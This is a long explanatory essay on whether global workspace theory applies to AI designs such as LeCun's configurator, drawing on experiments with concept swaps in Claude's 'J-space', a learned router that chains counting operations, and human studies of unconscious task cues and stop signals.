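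The supervisor works on contents as well as on the modules that produce them. In a robot with a supervisor, "pick up the red screw" could arrive as a suggestion, which the supervisor could broadcast or ignore. The supervisor also contains the working memory and helps determine each module's next inputs, so it combines the two jobs that opponents of the top-down attention view want to keep separate.

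DeepThought is only a design. Oliveira and colleagues report no experiments with it and don't say how the supervisor would learn which tokens to attend to. Still, their proposal shows that LeCun's configurator would need access to individual candidates, and a way to admit or reject each one, to select contents directly. Its inputs from the other modules might already give it that access, but LeCun doesn't describe any outputs for admitting or rejecting candidates.

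### Contents and instructions in a language model

The best experimental evidence about selected contents in a machine comes from a language model with no supervisor. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) located the reportable representations in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the space of activity that can be made by combining a small number of these patterns.

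Gurnee and colleagues test what a content does by exchanging it for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the model's activity lay along the patterns for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

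On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this one, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers made the same kind of swap under different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the right new answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

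Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the model's activity. They used a different method to find a representation of each hidden step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the outside part changed it on 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space activity at its original values, swapping the outside part changed the answer on only 6%.

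Other experiments concern how a content enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the J-space in many layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

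These instructions bear directly on LeCun's proposal because they are extra tokens that change which contents become available while the model's weights stay the same. Mentioning citrus fruits could simply prime the model for oranges, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a bare mention of a concept can work almost as well as an instruction to focus on it. The arithmetic is harder to explain as priming, since the instruction contains neither nine nor seven.

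A further experiment is even closer to biased competition. The model read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. The next word had to be an adjective, and the model answered both questions correctly, but "adjective" entered the J-space only when the question was about the part of speech. That question specified a kind of information without naming the answer, much as an instruction to report the black letters doesn't mention an N. Because the passage was held constant, the experiment also directly demonstrates state-dependent selection, at least if the J-space is a workspace.

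The model can also use information that is not in the J-space. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written, but no number appears in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, the count appears. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65, but the same replacement had no effect on where it broke its lines. A robot might likewise use the colour of a screw to guide its gripper without making "red" available to its other modules.

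A content can also act as a means of control. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which a language model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space had little effect on the model's ability to name France. But it made the model roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country, so suppressing the response depended on the content.

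### How much like a workspace the J-space is

Whether this evidence applies to workspace selection depends on how closely the J-space resembles a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no clearly separate input processors and that information moves forward through its layers instead of around a loop. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it probably misses some of what the model has available.

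Dehaene and Naccache were concerned about capacity. The J-space can hold about 25 active patterns at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The comparison may be misleading, because several patterns can describe one thing. After reading only the word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. A new category replaced the old one within a few words.

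Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model, whereas their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons. They consider this largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. They give more weight to the lack of self-sustaining activity, since a transformer only responds to input. Its successive layers and its use of its own earlier output as input may partly make up for this.

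Their concern about ignition matters most for the configurator because it concerns whether contents really compete. They proposed presenting a stimulus at gradually increasing strengths to see whether it enters the J-space suddenly. Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test by mixing the input representations of two countries in different proportions, using 16 pairs of names in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply from one country to the other. Even when the mixture was as ambiguous as possible, the later layers tended to settle on one country.

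Dehaene and Naccache accept that this looks like all-or-none entry. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic also made it perform moderately worse, as expected if the two tasks shared a limited resource. They are still unsure whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

The mixing experiment weakens the argument, as applied to LeCun's design, that softmax can only blend. Each attention step in the model is a graded weighting, as Butlin and colleagues say, but the trained network as a whole can turn a blend into something close to a choice. A world model built from transformer blocks might learn to do the same, but it might not. A robot that only fits screws would be under less pressure to develop a flexible shared store than a language model, which has to answer questions about almost anything.

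### Testing a configurator

Engineers could adapt these experiments to find out whether a trained configurator selects contents. They would begin by locating the representations of the red and blue screws in the robot's estimated state of the world. If they replaced "red screw" with "blue screw" there and left the settings alone, the planner, the cost module and the memory should all begin to treat the blue screw as the one the robot has seen. If only the planner changed, the representation would be local to planning. (Even if all of them changed, this would be global broadcast only if perception could read the state too.)

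They could then keep the camera image fixed and swap the settings between two tasks, one that needs the red screw and one that needs the blue. The table shows the expected results.

| Test | If the settings select contents | If the settings only change processing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the settings, with the same image | One screw replaces the other in the state | Both screws remain, perhaps at different strengths |
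| Gradually brighten one screw | The state switches suddenly from one screw to the other, and new settings move the switching point | The strengths change smoothly |
| Use two red screws and reverse their brightness | The brighter one enters, unless the settings also specify a location | Both enter, whichever is brighter |

In the worked example, a bonus of 2 for red would move the switching point by exactly 2, because a blue screw would need a score 2 higher than before to tie with a red one. The shift would be less exact in a trained network, but it should go in the same direction.

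Settings could also affect the robot's behaviour without changing the contents of its state. Engineers could test for this by exchanging the settings while holding the state at its original value, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the J-space. Suppose exchanging the settings normally makes the robot pick up the other screw in 80% of trials, but in only 10% when the state is held fixed. Most of the effect would then depend on a change of content. If the figure stayed at 80%, the settings would be acting on the modules that read the state, for example by changing the planner's goal.

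The hardest part would be finding the contents. Gurnee and colleagues could use the model's vocabulary, but a robot trained only on video and movement has no words. Engineers could look for patterns that affect its later actions, averaged over many situations, but settings affect actions too. To distinguish contents from settings, engineers would have to test each pattern in several roles. If a pattern represents the red screw, it should help the robot reach for the screw, predict where it will roll, and find it again after an interruption. A pattern that only strengthens the response to red would affect how the robot sees every red object on the bench, and wouldn't help it remember where the screw was.

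## Whether the configurator can call on modules one after another

A configurator that selected contents would still satisfy only half of GWT-4. The other half is querying modules in succession, with each module's answer shaping the next request. An old washing machine uses its parts in succession but makes no queries, because it spins after rinsing however dirty the water is.

### Planning a dinner party

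Butlin and colleagues list the kinds of call the planner makes in their dinner-party example but don't give the answers, so the answers below are invented.

1. Look in the fridge. It holds eggs and spinach but no meat, so the planner needs a meatless dish.
2. Recall earlier dinners. A cheese soufflé went well, but one of the guests has since given up dairy.
3. Imagine how the soufflé would taste without cheese. It would be bland, so the planner considers omelettes.
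4. Imagine how hard omelettes would be to cook. They are easy, but the host would have to make each one at the last minute.
5. Imagine the guests together. With the host at the stove, two people who dislike each other would have the table to themselves.
6. Evaluate the evening. It would go badly, so the planner returns to memory for an egg dish that keeps.
7. Decide on a frittata, and make it in the afternoon.

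If there had been leftover lasagne and a different guest list, the search could have ended at the first call. The sixth call went back to memory only because of what the planner imagined at the fifth. A programmer could write this sequence in advance, but would have to foresee every such detour. The workspace has to hold the goal and also put each answer into a form that the next process can use.

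### The same task in LeCun's design

In LeCun's design, the planning loop always runs the modules in the same order. Before the loop starts, the configurator sets a subgoal and prepares the modules for it.

Two exchanges in this design fit the definition of a query. The world model can send a query to the short-term memory, which compares it with a set of stored keys and returns a blend of the values whose keys match best. The actor's proposals also work like queries, because the score for one plan shapes the next. For example, if the robot's first plan would produce cold omelettes, its second plan will try to avoid that. But in both cases the design fixes which module receives the request. A bad score leads the actor to propose another plan, and nothing in the loop allows the robot to respond by checking the fridge or searching for another recipe instead.

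| What comes back | Its effect within the loop | Its effect on the next configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Perception's estimate of the kitchen | Planning starts from it | Possible, but LeCun gives no rule |
| States retrieved from memory | The world model fills in or corrects its estimate | Possible, but LeCun gives no rule |
| The score for a plan | The actor revises the plan | None described, and the loop can repeat under the same settings |
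| A new view of the kitchen after acting | A new planning episode starts | The natural point for a new subgoal, but LeCun specifies neither the trigger nor the choice |

Every answer in the table could reach the configurator, since it takes input from all the other modules. It could set the subgoal of seeing what is in the fridge, receive the result, and then configure the agent to retrieve dinners made with eggs. This would be successive querying, with a whole planning episode for each call. The wiring for it exists, but the rule that turns an answer into the next subgoal does not. (System M might supply a trigger, such as high prediction error, though that signal would not identify the right subgoal.)

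This is LeCun's open problem of how the configurator can learn to break a complex task into subgoals. It is harder for queries than for other subgoals, because the planner's objective often doesn't favour seeking information. LeCun describes planning as finding a sequence of actions that minimises the average cost over several predicted futures, or some mix of the average and the variance. Suppose the kitchen contains either eggs or rice, with equal probability. Attempting a dish without its main ingredient has a cost of 10, and looking first has a cost of 1.

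| Plan | Cost if there are eggs | Cost if there is rice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an omelette | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Look, then make an omelette | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Look, then cook whichever dish is possible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last plan is much the best, but its second action depends on what the robot sees, so it isn't a fixed sequence. A planner that considers only fixed sequences compares 5 for acting without looking with 6 for looking first, so it doesn't look. Penalising variance makes no difference, since the variance is 25 for both. Replanning after every action doesn't help either, because the robot will look only if the planner picks a plan that starts with looking.

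A designer could let the planner search over branching plans, or add a curiosity drive, which LeCun includes among the possible intrinsic costs. But a curious robot might inspect something irrelevant, such as the cutlery. A configurator that could set "find out what there is to cook" as a subgoal would solve the problem more directly.

### Subgoals without queries

LeCun's agent can also get subgoals from hierarchical planning. In his two-level example, the higher level starts from an abstract state, *s*₂[0], and searches for two abstract actions, *a*₂[2] and *a*₂[4], that minimise the cost of the final state, *C*(*s*₂[4]). These actions set the conditions the lower level must meet at times 2 and 4. For the robot host, the goal "dinner on the table at eight" might produce the condition "ingredients on the counter by seven".

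A single search through one world model finds both conditions. The agent doesn't have to consult memory or look at anything between finding the first and the second. LeCun suggests that optimising all the levels jointly would be better, so that a difficulty at the lower level could change the higher-level plan. That would add feedback, but only between levels of the same planner.

A system can search extensively without choosing which modules to use. *WARP-JEPA* describes the standard H-JEPA procedure, in which each level starts with between 25 and 800 candidate action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. One level can therefore evaluate up to 72,000 versions of its plan before the agent moves, and every evaluation uses the same predictor. *WARP-JEPA*'s own method replaces the repeated rounds with a single pass that proposes several plans, from which the system picks the best.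 This changes how long the search takes, but the same modules take part in it.

Subgoals of this kind work well, especially on long tasks. The table gives success rates for planners with and without them. The first five rows come from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and the last two from Masip and colleagues.

| Task | Without subgoals | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm, moving a box | 0% | 60% |
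| Real robot arm, opening and closing drawers | 30% | 70% |
| Pushing a block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Pushing a block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |
| Pushing a block to a standard target, last 25 steps | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| Pushing a block to a standard target, last 75 steps | 3.5% | 91.8% |

The block-pushing results from the two papers are not directly comparable. Masip and colleagues' system always pushes the block to the same target, while the other planner receives a different goal image each time.

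Zhang and colleagues suggest why subgoals help. They measured how steadily the cost falls while an expert performs a task, on a scale where 1 means it falls throughout. Across four environments, the cost of reaching the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for the cost of reaching the final goal. The cost of reaching the final goal therefore sometimes rises after a good move, which can mislead a planner that follows it.

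Masip and colleagues come closest to subgoals that depend on answers. Every 25 steps, their network predicts the next subgoal from the current state, so the prediction can reflect what has happened since the last one. But the network always makes the same kind of prediction, and it does so every 25 steps whether or not the agent has reached the last subgoal. In a common type of failure, the subgoal looks right but the agent drifts away from the block and never recovers. In other failures, the agent is missing from the subgoal the network produces. The system doesn't check a subgoal before pursuing it, whereas the dinner planner rejected the omelettes before it started cooking.

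### Successive broadcasts in a simulated robot

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, describes a controller in which one broadcast leads to the next. The controller drives a simulated two-wheeled robot among three coloured cylinders, and the robot's camera can see only the cylinder straight ahead. A reactive circuit generates candidate actions immediately, but a veto blocks each one until its salience, or strength, passes a threshold.

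This delay gives an inner circuit time to rehearse possible actions. The workspace broadcasts the current image to several association areas, which respond with the images they have learned to predict after particular actions. These images compete, and the winner becomes the next broadcast. That broadcast prompts further associations, so the robot can predict the results of several actions in a row.

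Shanahan gives the timing of one episode in update cycles:

- **Cycles 0 to 4:** A green cylinder comes into view. One motor area proposes turning right and another proposes turning left. Turning right has the higher salience.
- **Cycles 7 and 8:** The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder. The image of a red cylinder, which the robot expects to see after turning right, then enters the workspace.
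- **Cycles 11 to 13:** The red image activates "punish" neurons. The salience of turning right falls, and turning left becomes the selected action.
- **Cycles 14 to 16:** The green image returns to the workspace, which broadcasts it again.
- **Cycle 20:** The image of a blue cylinder enters the workspace and activates "reward" neurons.
- **Cycles 22 and 23:** The veto lifts, and the robot turns left.

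The workspace broadcast the green cylinder twice, followed by red the first time and blue the second. The camera's view stayed the same, but the selected action changed because the first rehearsal turned out badly. In this small case, the answer to one query changed the next query.

The robot can also rehearse only one sort of action, predicting what it would see if it turned. A predefined script taught it which view follows which action, which actions to propose and which colours are bad. Shanahan calls the system's backtracking very crude. After a bad result it returns to the original image and starts again, and it leaves large parts of the space of possible plans unexplored.

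The rehearsal broadly resembles LeCun's planning loop. Both systems imagine an action, predict its result, score the result and try something else. Shanahan's robot broadcasts its predictions, while LeCun's agent passes them directly from module to module. Neither needs a configurator to alternate between imagining and evaluating, and that alternation accounts for calls 3 to 6 of the dinner party fairly well. A configurator would be more useful for switching between different kinds of call, such as in the return to memory.

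### A roadmap that leaves the training open

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) proposes a more flexible system. It would connect separately trained networks, such as those for vision, language and movement, through a workspace that translates between their internal formats. Attention would determine which networks are connected to the workspace at any moment.

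The mechanism resembles attention in a transformer. The workspace holds a representation of the current task, which produces a query vector. Each module produces a key vector, and a module whose key matches the query gains access. An unusually strong or surprising input has a "master key" that matches any query, so a smoke alarm could interrupt the dinner planning.

In VanRullen and Kanai's proposal, the system would handle a complex task by using top-down attention repeatedly to recruit one function at a time. They describe this as slow and effortful, which they consider the tradeoff for being able to combine modules in almost any way. One of the modules could be a world model, which the system would query repeatedly to predict future states. This world model would take part only when attention recruited it, whereas the one in LeCun's design takes part in every planning episode.

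If the workspace's contents help form the query, as Butlin and colleagues suggest, one module's answer can determine which module is called next. A representation of eggs in the workspace could produce a query that matches the key for memories of cooking. A memory of a soufflé could then produce a query that matches the key for imagining tastes.

Butlin and colleagues object that the roadmap doesn't explain how to train attention to select among the possible inputs, and especially how training would produce the long, useful sequences that a complex task needs. They think training could produce such sequences if they helped the system, because information can loop between the workspace and the modules, but that devising suitable training may be a significant challenge. VanRullen and Kanai are both among Butlin's eighteen co-authors, and their own paper had already listed the problem as unsolved.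 It suggests several things that attention might learn to optimise, including reward, survival and the rate of learning, but doesn't choose between them.

*Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) argues that a cycle of selection and broadcast can run specialised modules in any order, provided the system switches its selection well. That is right, but switching well is most of the difficulty. With three modules and 20 steps there are 3²⁰ possible orders, or about 3.5 billion. Gradient descent doesn't have to try them one at a time, but it needs some signal that a sequence is getting better.

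### Learning to chain operations

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, trained a controller for a system that adds two numbers by counting up in ones. The system gives only the last digit of the sum, so 9 + 4 gives 3.

The system has three modules, none of which can add two numbers. An input module puts the second number into the workspace, an incrementer raises the number there by one, and an output module gives the answer. To work out 3 + 2, the system has to use the input module once to put 2 in the workspace, then the incrementer three times, and then the output module. The second number is visible only at the first of 20 time steps, while the first remains available throughout as an instruction.

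A controller called the router opens and closes the gates between the modules and the workspace. It is a small recurrent network, which means that it carries some memory from each step to the next. At each step it produces three gate values that sum to 1: *a* for the input module, *b* for the incrementer and *c* for the output module. In the simplest version, the workspace then becomes

*w*[*t*] = *a V*[*t*] + *b* Inc(*b w*[*t*−1]) + *c D*[*t*].

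Here *V* is the state of the input module, *D* is the state of the output module, and Inc moves a digit up by one. The gate *b* appears twice because it scales the digit on its way into the incrementer and on its way back. If *b* is 0.95, each increment preserves about 90% of the signal, and nine increments preserve only 40%. If *b* is 0.99, nine increments preserve 83%. Long chains therefore work best when the router puts almost all its weight on one module at a time.

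Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen first built the modules by hand and trained only the router, which learned the right sequence for all 90 combinations of numbers. In a harder version, the second number was an image of a handwritten digit, and the system had to learn the incrementer and the translations into and out of the workspace. They trained the incrementer while supplying the correct gate sequences, then froze it and trained the router to find the sequences itself. Accuracy was 90.0%. This router often kept incrementing after it had sent out the answer. The researchers expect better training settings to fix this.

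They compared the hand-built version with two standard networks, an LSTM (the same kind of recurrent network as the router) and a transformer, neither of which had modules or a workspace. Each system was trained on some values of the first number and tested on others. The workspace system did significantly better in every condition except one, where the systems trained on 1 to 7 and had to add 8. It also took longer to answer when the first number was larger, as expected if it was counting. The internal states of the other networks barely changed over time, which suggests that they had memorised answers.

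The workspace system had an advantage in this comparison because its hand-built incrementer already performed the operation the task requires, while the other networks had to learn arithmetic from examples. The results show that a router can learn to use good modules in the right order, but not how much of the benefit came from the workspace and how much from having the right modules.

The router's only input is the first number, so it receives nothing from the workspace, and this matters for GWT-4. If someone changed the workspace's 3 to a 7 after the first increment of 3 + 2, the router would open the same gates as before, and the answer would be 9 instead of 5. The system runs its modules in succession, but no module's output affects what the router does next. Like the washing machine, it follows a fixed programme, although it learned its nine programmes and can choose the right one.

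### What a configurator would have to learn

The router is a small configurator. It receives a task and produces settings, but does not carry the contents itself. LeCun's configurator can also route signals and, unlike the router, receives inputs from other modules.

To match the experiment, the configurator would have to change its settings at every step of a task instead of once before each planning episode. It would need some memory of how far through the sequence it was, and it would have to detect when to stop and send the result to the actor. The modules would also need a common format so that each could use the previous one's output. In the harder version of the experiment, the system learned this format in separate training before the router started learning.

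The router was also easier to train than a configurator would be. It controlled three gates, needed sequences of at most 11 steps, and received an error signal at all 20 time steps. The robot host's configurator might receive an error signal only at the end of the evening, for failing to check who eats dairy, and the modules it was adjusting might still be learning.

A configurator could match the experiment and still not be capable of successive querying. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest extending their router so that it opens gates according to the contents of the workspace and the modules. To test whether a configurator had learned to do this, the task could be changed from adding 3 to counting up to 7 from whatever digit is in the workspace. Starting from 2 takes five increments, and starting from 5 takes two. A controller that receives only the instruction "7" has to use the same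 number of increments every time, so with ten equally likely starting digits it would succeed on one trial in ten. A configurator that did much better would have to be using the modules' outputs.

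## Evidence from people on control and awareness

A configurator that used one module's output to choose its next request would meet the second half of GWT-4, but it might not make any of the outputs conscious. Control may also occur without consciousness in people. Psychologists have tested this by hiding the cues that tell people which task to do or when to stop.

If a cue that someone never consciously sees can change their task set, then changing task sets, as the configurator does, is not enough to make contents conscious.

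This argument is limited because a task set that a hidden cue activates could still affect what people become conscious of next, as Baars's contexts do. For example, they might become conscious of a word's sound instead of its meaning.

### Unseen cues for the wrong task

In *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (2007), Lau and Passingham had people judge either the sound of a word (whether it had two syllables) or its meaning (whether it named a concrete object). A square or a diamond before each word indicated which judgement to make. Shortly before this instruction, a smaller square or diamond appeared, called a prime. On some trials the prime matched the instruction, and on others it was the shape for the other task.

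The instruction also hid the prime, because its outline fitted around the smaller shape. Oddly, this masking worked better after a longer gap. Leonard and Chiu (2007) report in *What You Set Is Not What You See* that people couldn't tell the primes apart when the instruction came 83 milliseconds after them, but could see them more easily when the gap was 16 milliseconds.

Lau and Passingham scanned twelve people and excluded two who had identified the primes better in the condition meant to hide them. The other ten were slower and less accurate after a prime for the wrong task, but only when the prime was hard to see. On those trials, activity rose in part of the right prefrontal cortex and in brain regions that handle the wrong task, and fell in regions that handle the right one.

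If occasional glimpses of the prime had caused the effect, the more visible primes should have had a larger effect, but they had none. This is a good argument, but the sample of ten people is small. Leonard and Chiu add that the experiment had no neutral prime, so the extra prefrontal activity could mean that the brain was either detecting a conflict or preparing two tasks.

A matching prime might instead have helped people recognise the instruction sooner, without preparing them for a task, because the prime and the instruction could be the same shape. *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task* (Manly, Fish and colleagues, 2014) describes two attempts to separate these possibilities. Weibel and colleagues found that with a short gap, hidden letters sped up recognition of the instruction but had no effect on the word task. With a longer gap, the letters affected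 both, so the results did not rule out faster recognition as the explanation.

Reuss and colleagues removed the visible instruction on half the trials and told people to choose a task freely if they saw no instruction. People chose the task that matched the hidden instruction 53.9% of the time. They also identified hidden instructions 53.3% of the time, slightly above chance, but the people who were better at this did not show larger effects.

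Manly and colleagues went further by using primes that people never consciously connected with a task. The instructions for their 33 participants were a visible triangle or hexagon, and a hidden square or diamond reliably came before each one. In the next phase, high and low tones replaced the visible shapes, and each hidden shape came before both tasks equally often. Nobody reported noticing the hidden shapes, and in a later test participants identified them 50.05% of the time.

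When participants had to switch tasks, they took 2,834 milliseconds on average after a prime that fitted the new task and 3,062 after one that didn't. When they repeated a task, they were slower after a fitting prime (2,741 milliseconds, against 2,563), though this difference was not statistically significant. Over all trials, the primes had no effect. It makes sense for a task-set prime to matter most when the task set has to change, but the opposite trend on repeat trials makes the evidence less convincing. With two new but related tasks, the effect on switch trials just missed significance, although people who had shown priming before tended to show it again.

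### Unseen stop signals

Cancelling a response that is already under way seems an even clearer case of control. In *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues (2010) asked nineteen students to press a button to show which way an arrow pointed. The students had to hold back if the word STOP followed the arrow, but carry on if a control word such as BLUF followed. On half of the trials, strings of consonants hid the word.

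Four students could identify the hidden words better than chance, so the researchers excluded them. For the other fifteen, hidden stop signals almost never prevented a response but delayed it. In the slower half of responses, where the signal had the most time to take effect, the delay was about 26 milliseconds, or 5% of the average response time of about 520 milliseconds.

The table compares visible and hidden stop signals. The brain measurements are peak differences from the control word, in microvolts. The N2 and P3 are waves that usually appear when people stop a response.

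| Measure | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Responses stopped, second session | 54.5% | 0.14% |
| N2, front of the head | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| N2, further back | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| P3 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Slowing on the trial after a failure to stop, second session | 15 ms | 0.5 ms |

People with a larger frontal N2 after hidden stop signals also slowed down more, which suggests that these signals started the stopping process. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the choice of trials, since the measurements for visible signals come from trials where people stopped and those for hidden signals come from trials where they responded.

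The fifteen students may also have had slightly more information than their individual scores suggest. They identified the hidden words 52.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. This puts the group's average about 3.6 standard errors above 50%, even though no individual score differed significantly from chance. But the students could have guessed better than chance without seeing the words, and in a separate yes-or-no test nobody detected a hidden stop signal.

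Brain scans provide similar evidence. In *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010), hidden signals not to respond could activate the inferior frontal cortex and another control region, and greater activity was associated with more slowing of responses. A 2022 meta-analysis, *The Right Inferior Frontal Gyrus Plays an Important Role in Unconscious Information Processing*, found a consistent role for part of the same frontal area across studies of masked priming. The paper calls the analysis preliminary and warns that differences between the stimuli may have affected the results.

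### The workspace theorists' replies

Dehaene accepts that hidden stimuli can affect stopping and task switching, but he calls the effects "minuscule". He attributes them to failed ignition, in which a brief burst of prefrontal activity dies away before the workspace can sustain it. The weak P3 fits this explanation, because Mashour and colleagues had earlier treated a late wave of this kind as the most consistent sign of ignition in scalp recordings. They acknowledge that the wave's link with awareness is now disputed.

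The small size of the effects does little to support the claim that control requires awareness, since even a small effect would be a counterexample. The small size may also have another explanation. Horga and Maia (2012), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*, suggest that conscious and unconscious processes may use the same brain mechanisms and mostly perform the same computations, but with representations of different quality. On this view, a mask should weaken both control and awareness, because it degrades the representation of the cue.

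A better reply is that the hidden shapes influenced which task people did largely because of earlier conscious instruction. Before Lau and Passingham's participants were shown any hidden shapes, they had agreed to judge a word's sound after one shape and its meaning after the other. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* compares this with a runner who has decided to start at the sound of a pistol. The pistol triggers the run because of that earlier decision.

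Later experiments weaken this reply but don't defeat it. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* (2011), Wokke and colleagues report that on every trial they changed which hidden shape meant "don't respond", and the shapes still affected responses, so a hidden cue doesn't need a fixed, well-practised meaning. In Manly and colleagues' experiment, the participants never consciously learned what the hidden shapes predicted, but they did consciously learn the two tasks. Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) reviewed research on masked priming and concluded that setting up a new task set generally depends on conscious vision.

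### Chaining two operations

Dehaene and other workspace theorists also argue that people need awareness to pass the result of one operation to another. Sackur and Dehaene (2009) tested this in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* by asking people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the result with 5. If the digit was 4 and the operation was addition, the right answer was "larger", even though 4 is smaller than 5.

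When people could see the digit, they started the comparison, using the original digit, before they had finished the addition. When a mask hid the digit and people had to guess, they showed some ability to do each operation alone but none to chain them. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control.

There is a problem with this inference, because a chain can lose a weak signal whether or not it requires awareness. Suppose each of two operations has two possible results and gets the right one 55% of the time, independently of the other. If two errors cancel out, the chain gives the right answer with probability

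0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

An experimenter would need about 78,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. The leaky gates in Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's router caused a similar loss over long chains. A workspace theorist can reply that ignition solves this problem by restoring a signal to full strength before the next operation. On that account, chaining requires a strong signal, but the experiment doesn't show whether a strong signal could support chaining without awareness.

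Later work has not settled the matter. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar and colleagues (2012) reported that hidden multi-step subtractions helped people name the answers faster. In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Moors and Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the data and found only weak evidence for the effect. They also cited a failed replication and called the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive.

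Research on working memory gives the workspace theorists some support. Mashour and colleagues distinguish items that neurons actively represent from items that the brain stores silently, through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. A person can hold an item silently and unconsciously, but has to make it active again to transform it, for example by rotating an image in the mind. In a 2019 experiment by Trübutschek and colleagues, signs of conscious access returned when people had to transform a stored item. This result fits Sackur and Dehaene's claim, though the experiment tested transforming one item, not passing results between operations.

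PsyPost's *Conscious awareness changes how the brain processes conflicting information* reports that two kinds of conflict affected people's response times separately when they couldn't see the prime, but interacted when they could. Awareness may therefore help combine processes that can each run without it.

### Attention to things people don't see

Whether attention makes contents conscious is a separate question from whether control can work without awareness. In *Attention and consciousness: two distinct brain processes* (2007), Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued that it does not. They proposed that top-down attention and consciousness have different functions, and that each can occur without the other.

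The evidence for attention without consciousness is fairly strong. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) asked people to compare numbers and showed a hidden number just before each visible one. The hidden number affected responses only when people were attending at the moment it appeared.

Task sets can also change how the brain processes stimuli that people don't see, and this is the closest human parallel to LeCun's configurator. According to *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* (2012), a task set strengthens the processing that suits the task and weakens the rest. *Task cue transparency shapes cognitive and visual demands in task preparation* (2026) cites several studies in which, after people did a task about meaning, words they weren't aware of had stronger effects through their meanings.

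Mashour and colleagues object that many of these dissociations are incomplete. In some experiments, people attended to a location but didn't see a pattern there. They were probably aware of the location, and presumably couldn't direct attention to features of a pattern they hadn't seen. The number experiment has the same limitation, because people attended to a moment and not to the hidden number. Dehaene and Naccache argued in 2001 that an unconscious stimulus can't both start top-down control and be its target.

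Given that objection, attending to a particular content could still make it conscious. But the objection has little bearing on the configurator, because LeCun expects it to prime perception for general kinds of information, such as screws or hazards. In people, this kind of priming can favour a stimulus without bringing it into the workspace.

Dehaene explains the gap by making conscious access depend on the strength of the stimulus as well as on attention.

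| | Without top-down attention | With top-down attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak or interrupted stimulus** | Little brain activity and little or no priming | Brief priming, which can involve meaning, but no awareness |
| **Strong stimulus** | Strong activity in local areas, but no report while attention is elsewhere | Conscious access |

The configurator could at most move a stimulus from the left column to the right. (If Victor Lamme and Ned Block are right that a strong but unattended stimulus can already be part of a person's experience, top-down attention affects access more than experience.)

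Attention sometimes determines whether people see something. Mashour and colleagues cite experiments in which a cue shown up to 900 milliseconds after a faint stimulus made people aware of the stimulus when they would otherwise have missed it. The stimulus had gone by then, so the cue must have acted on a trace in the brain. A defender of the top-down attention view could fairly say that a late change in attention settings let the stimulus into awareness.

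### Awareness without top-down attention

Koch and Tsuchiya's case for consciousness without attention relies partly on experiments in which people do two tasks at once. While doing a difficult letter task in the centre of a screen, people could still tell whether a photograph at the edge contained an animal. They struggled to distinguish much simpler shapes in the same place, which suggests that the letter task took up most of their attention.

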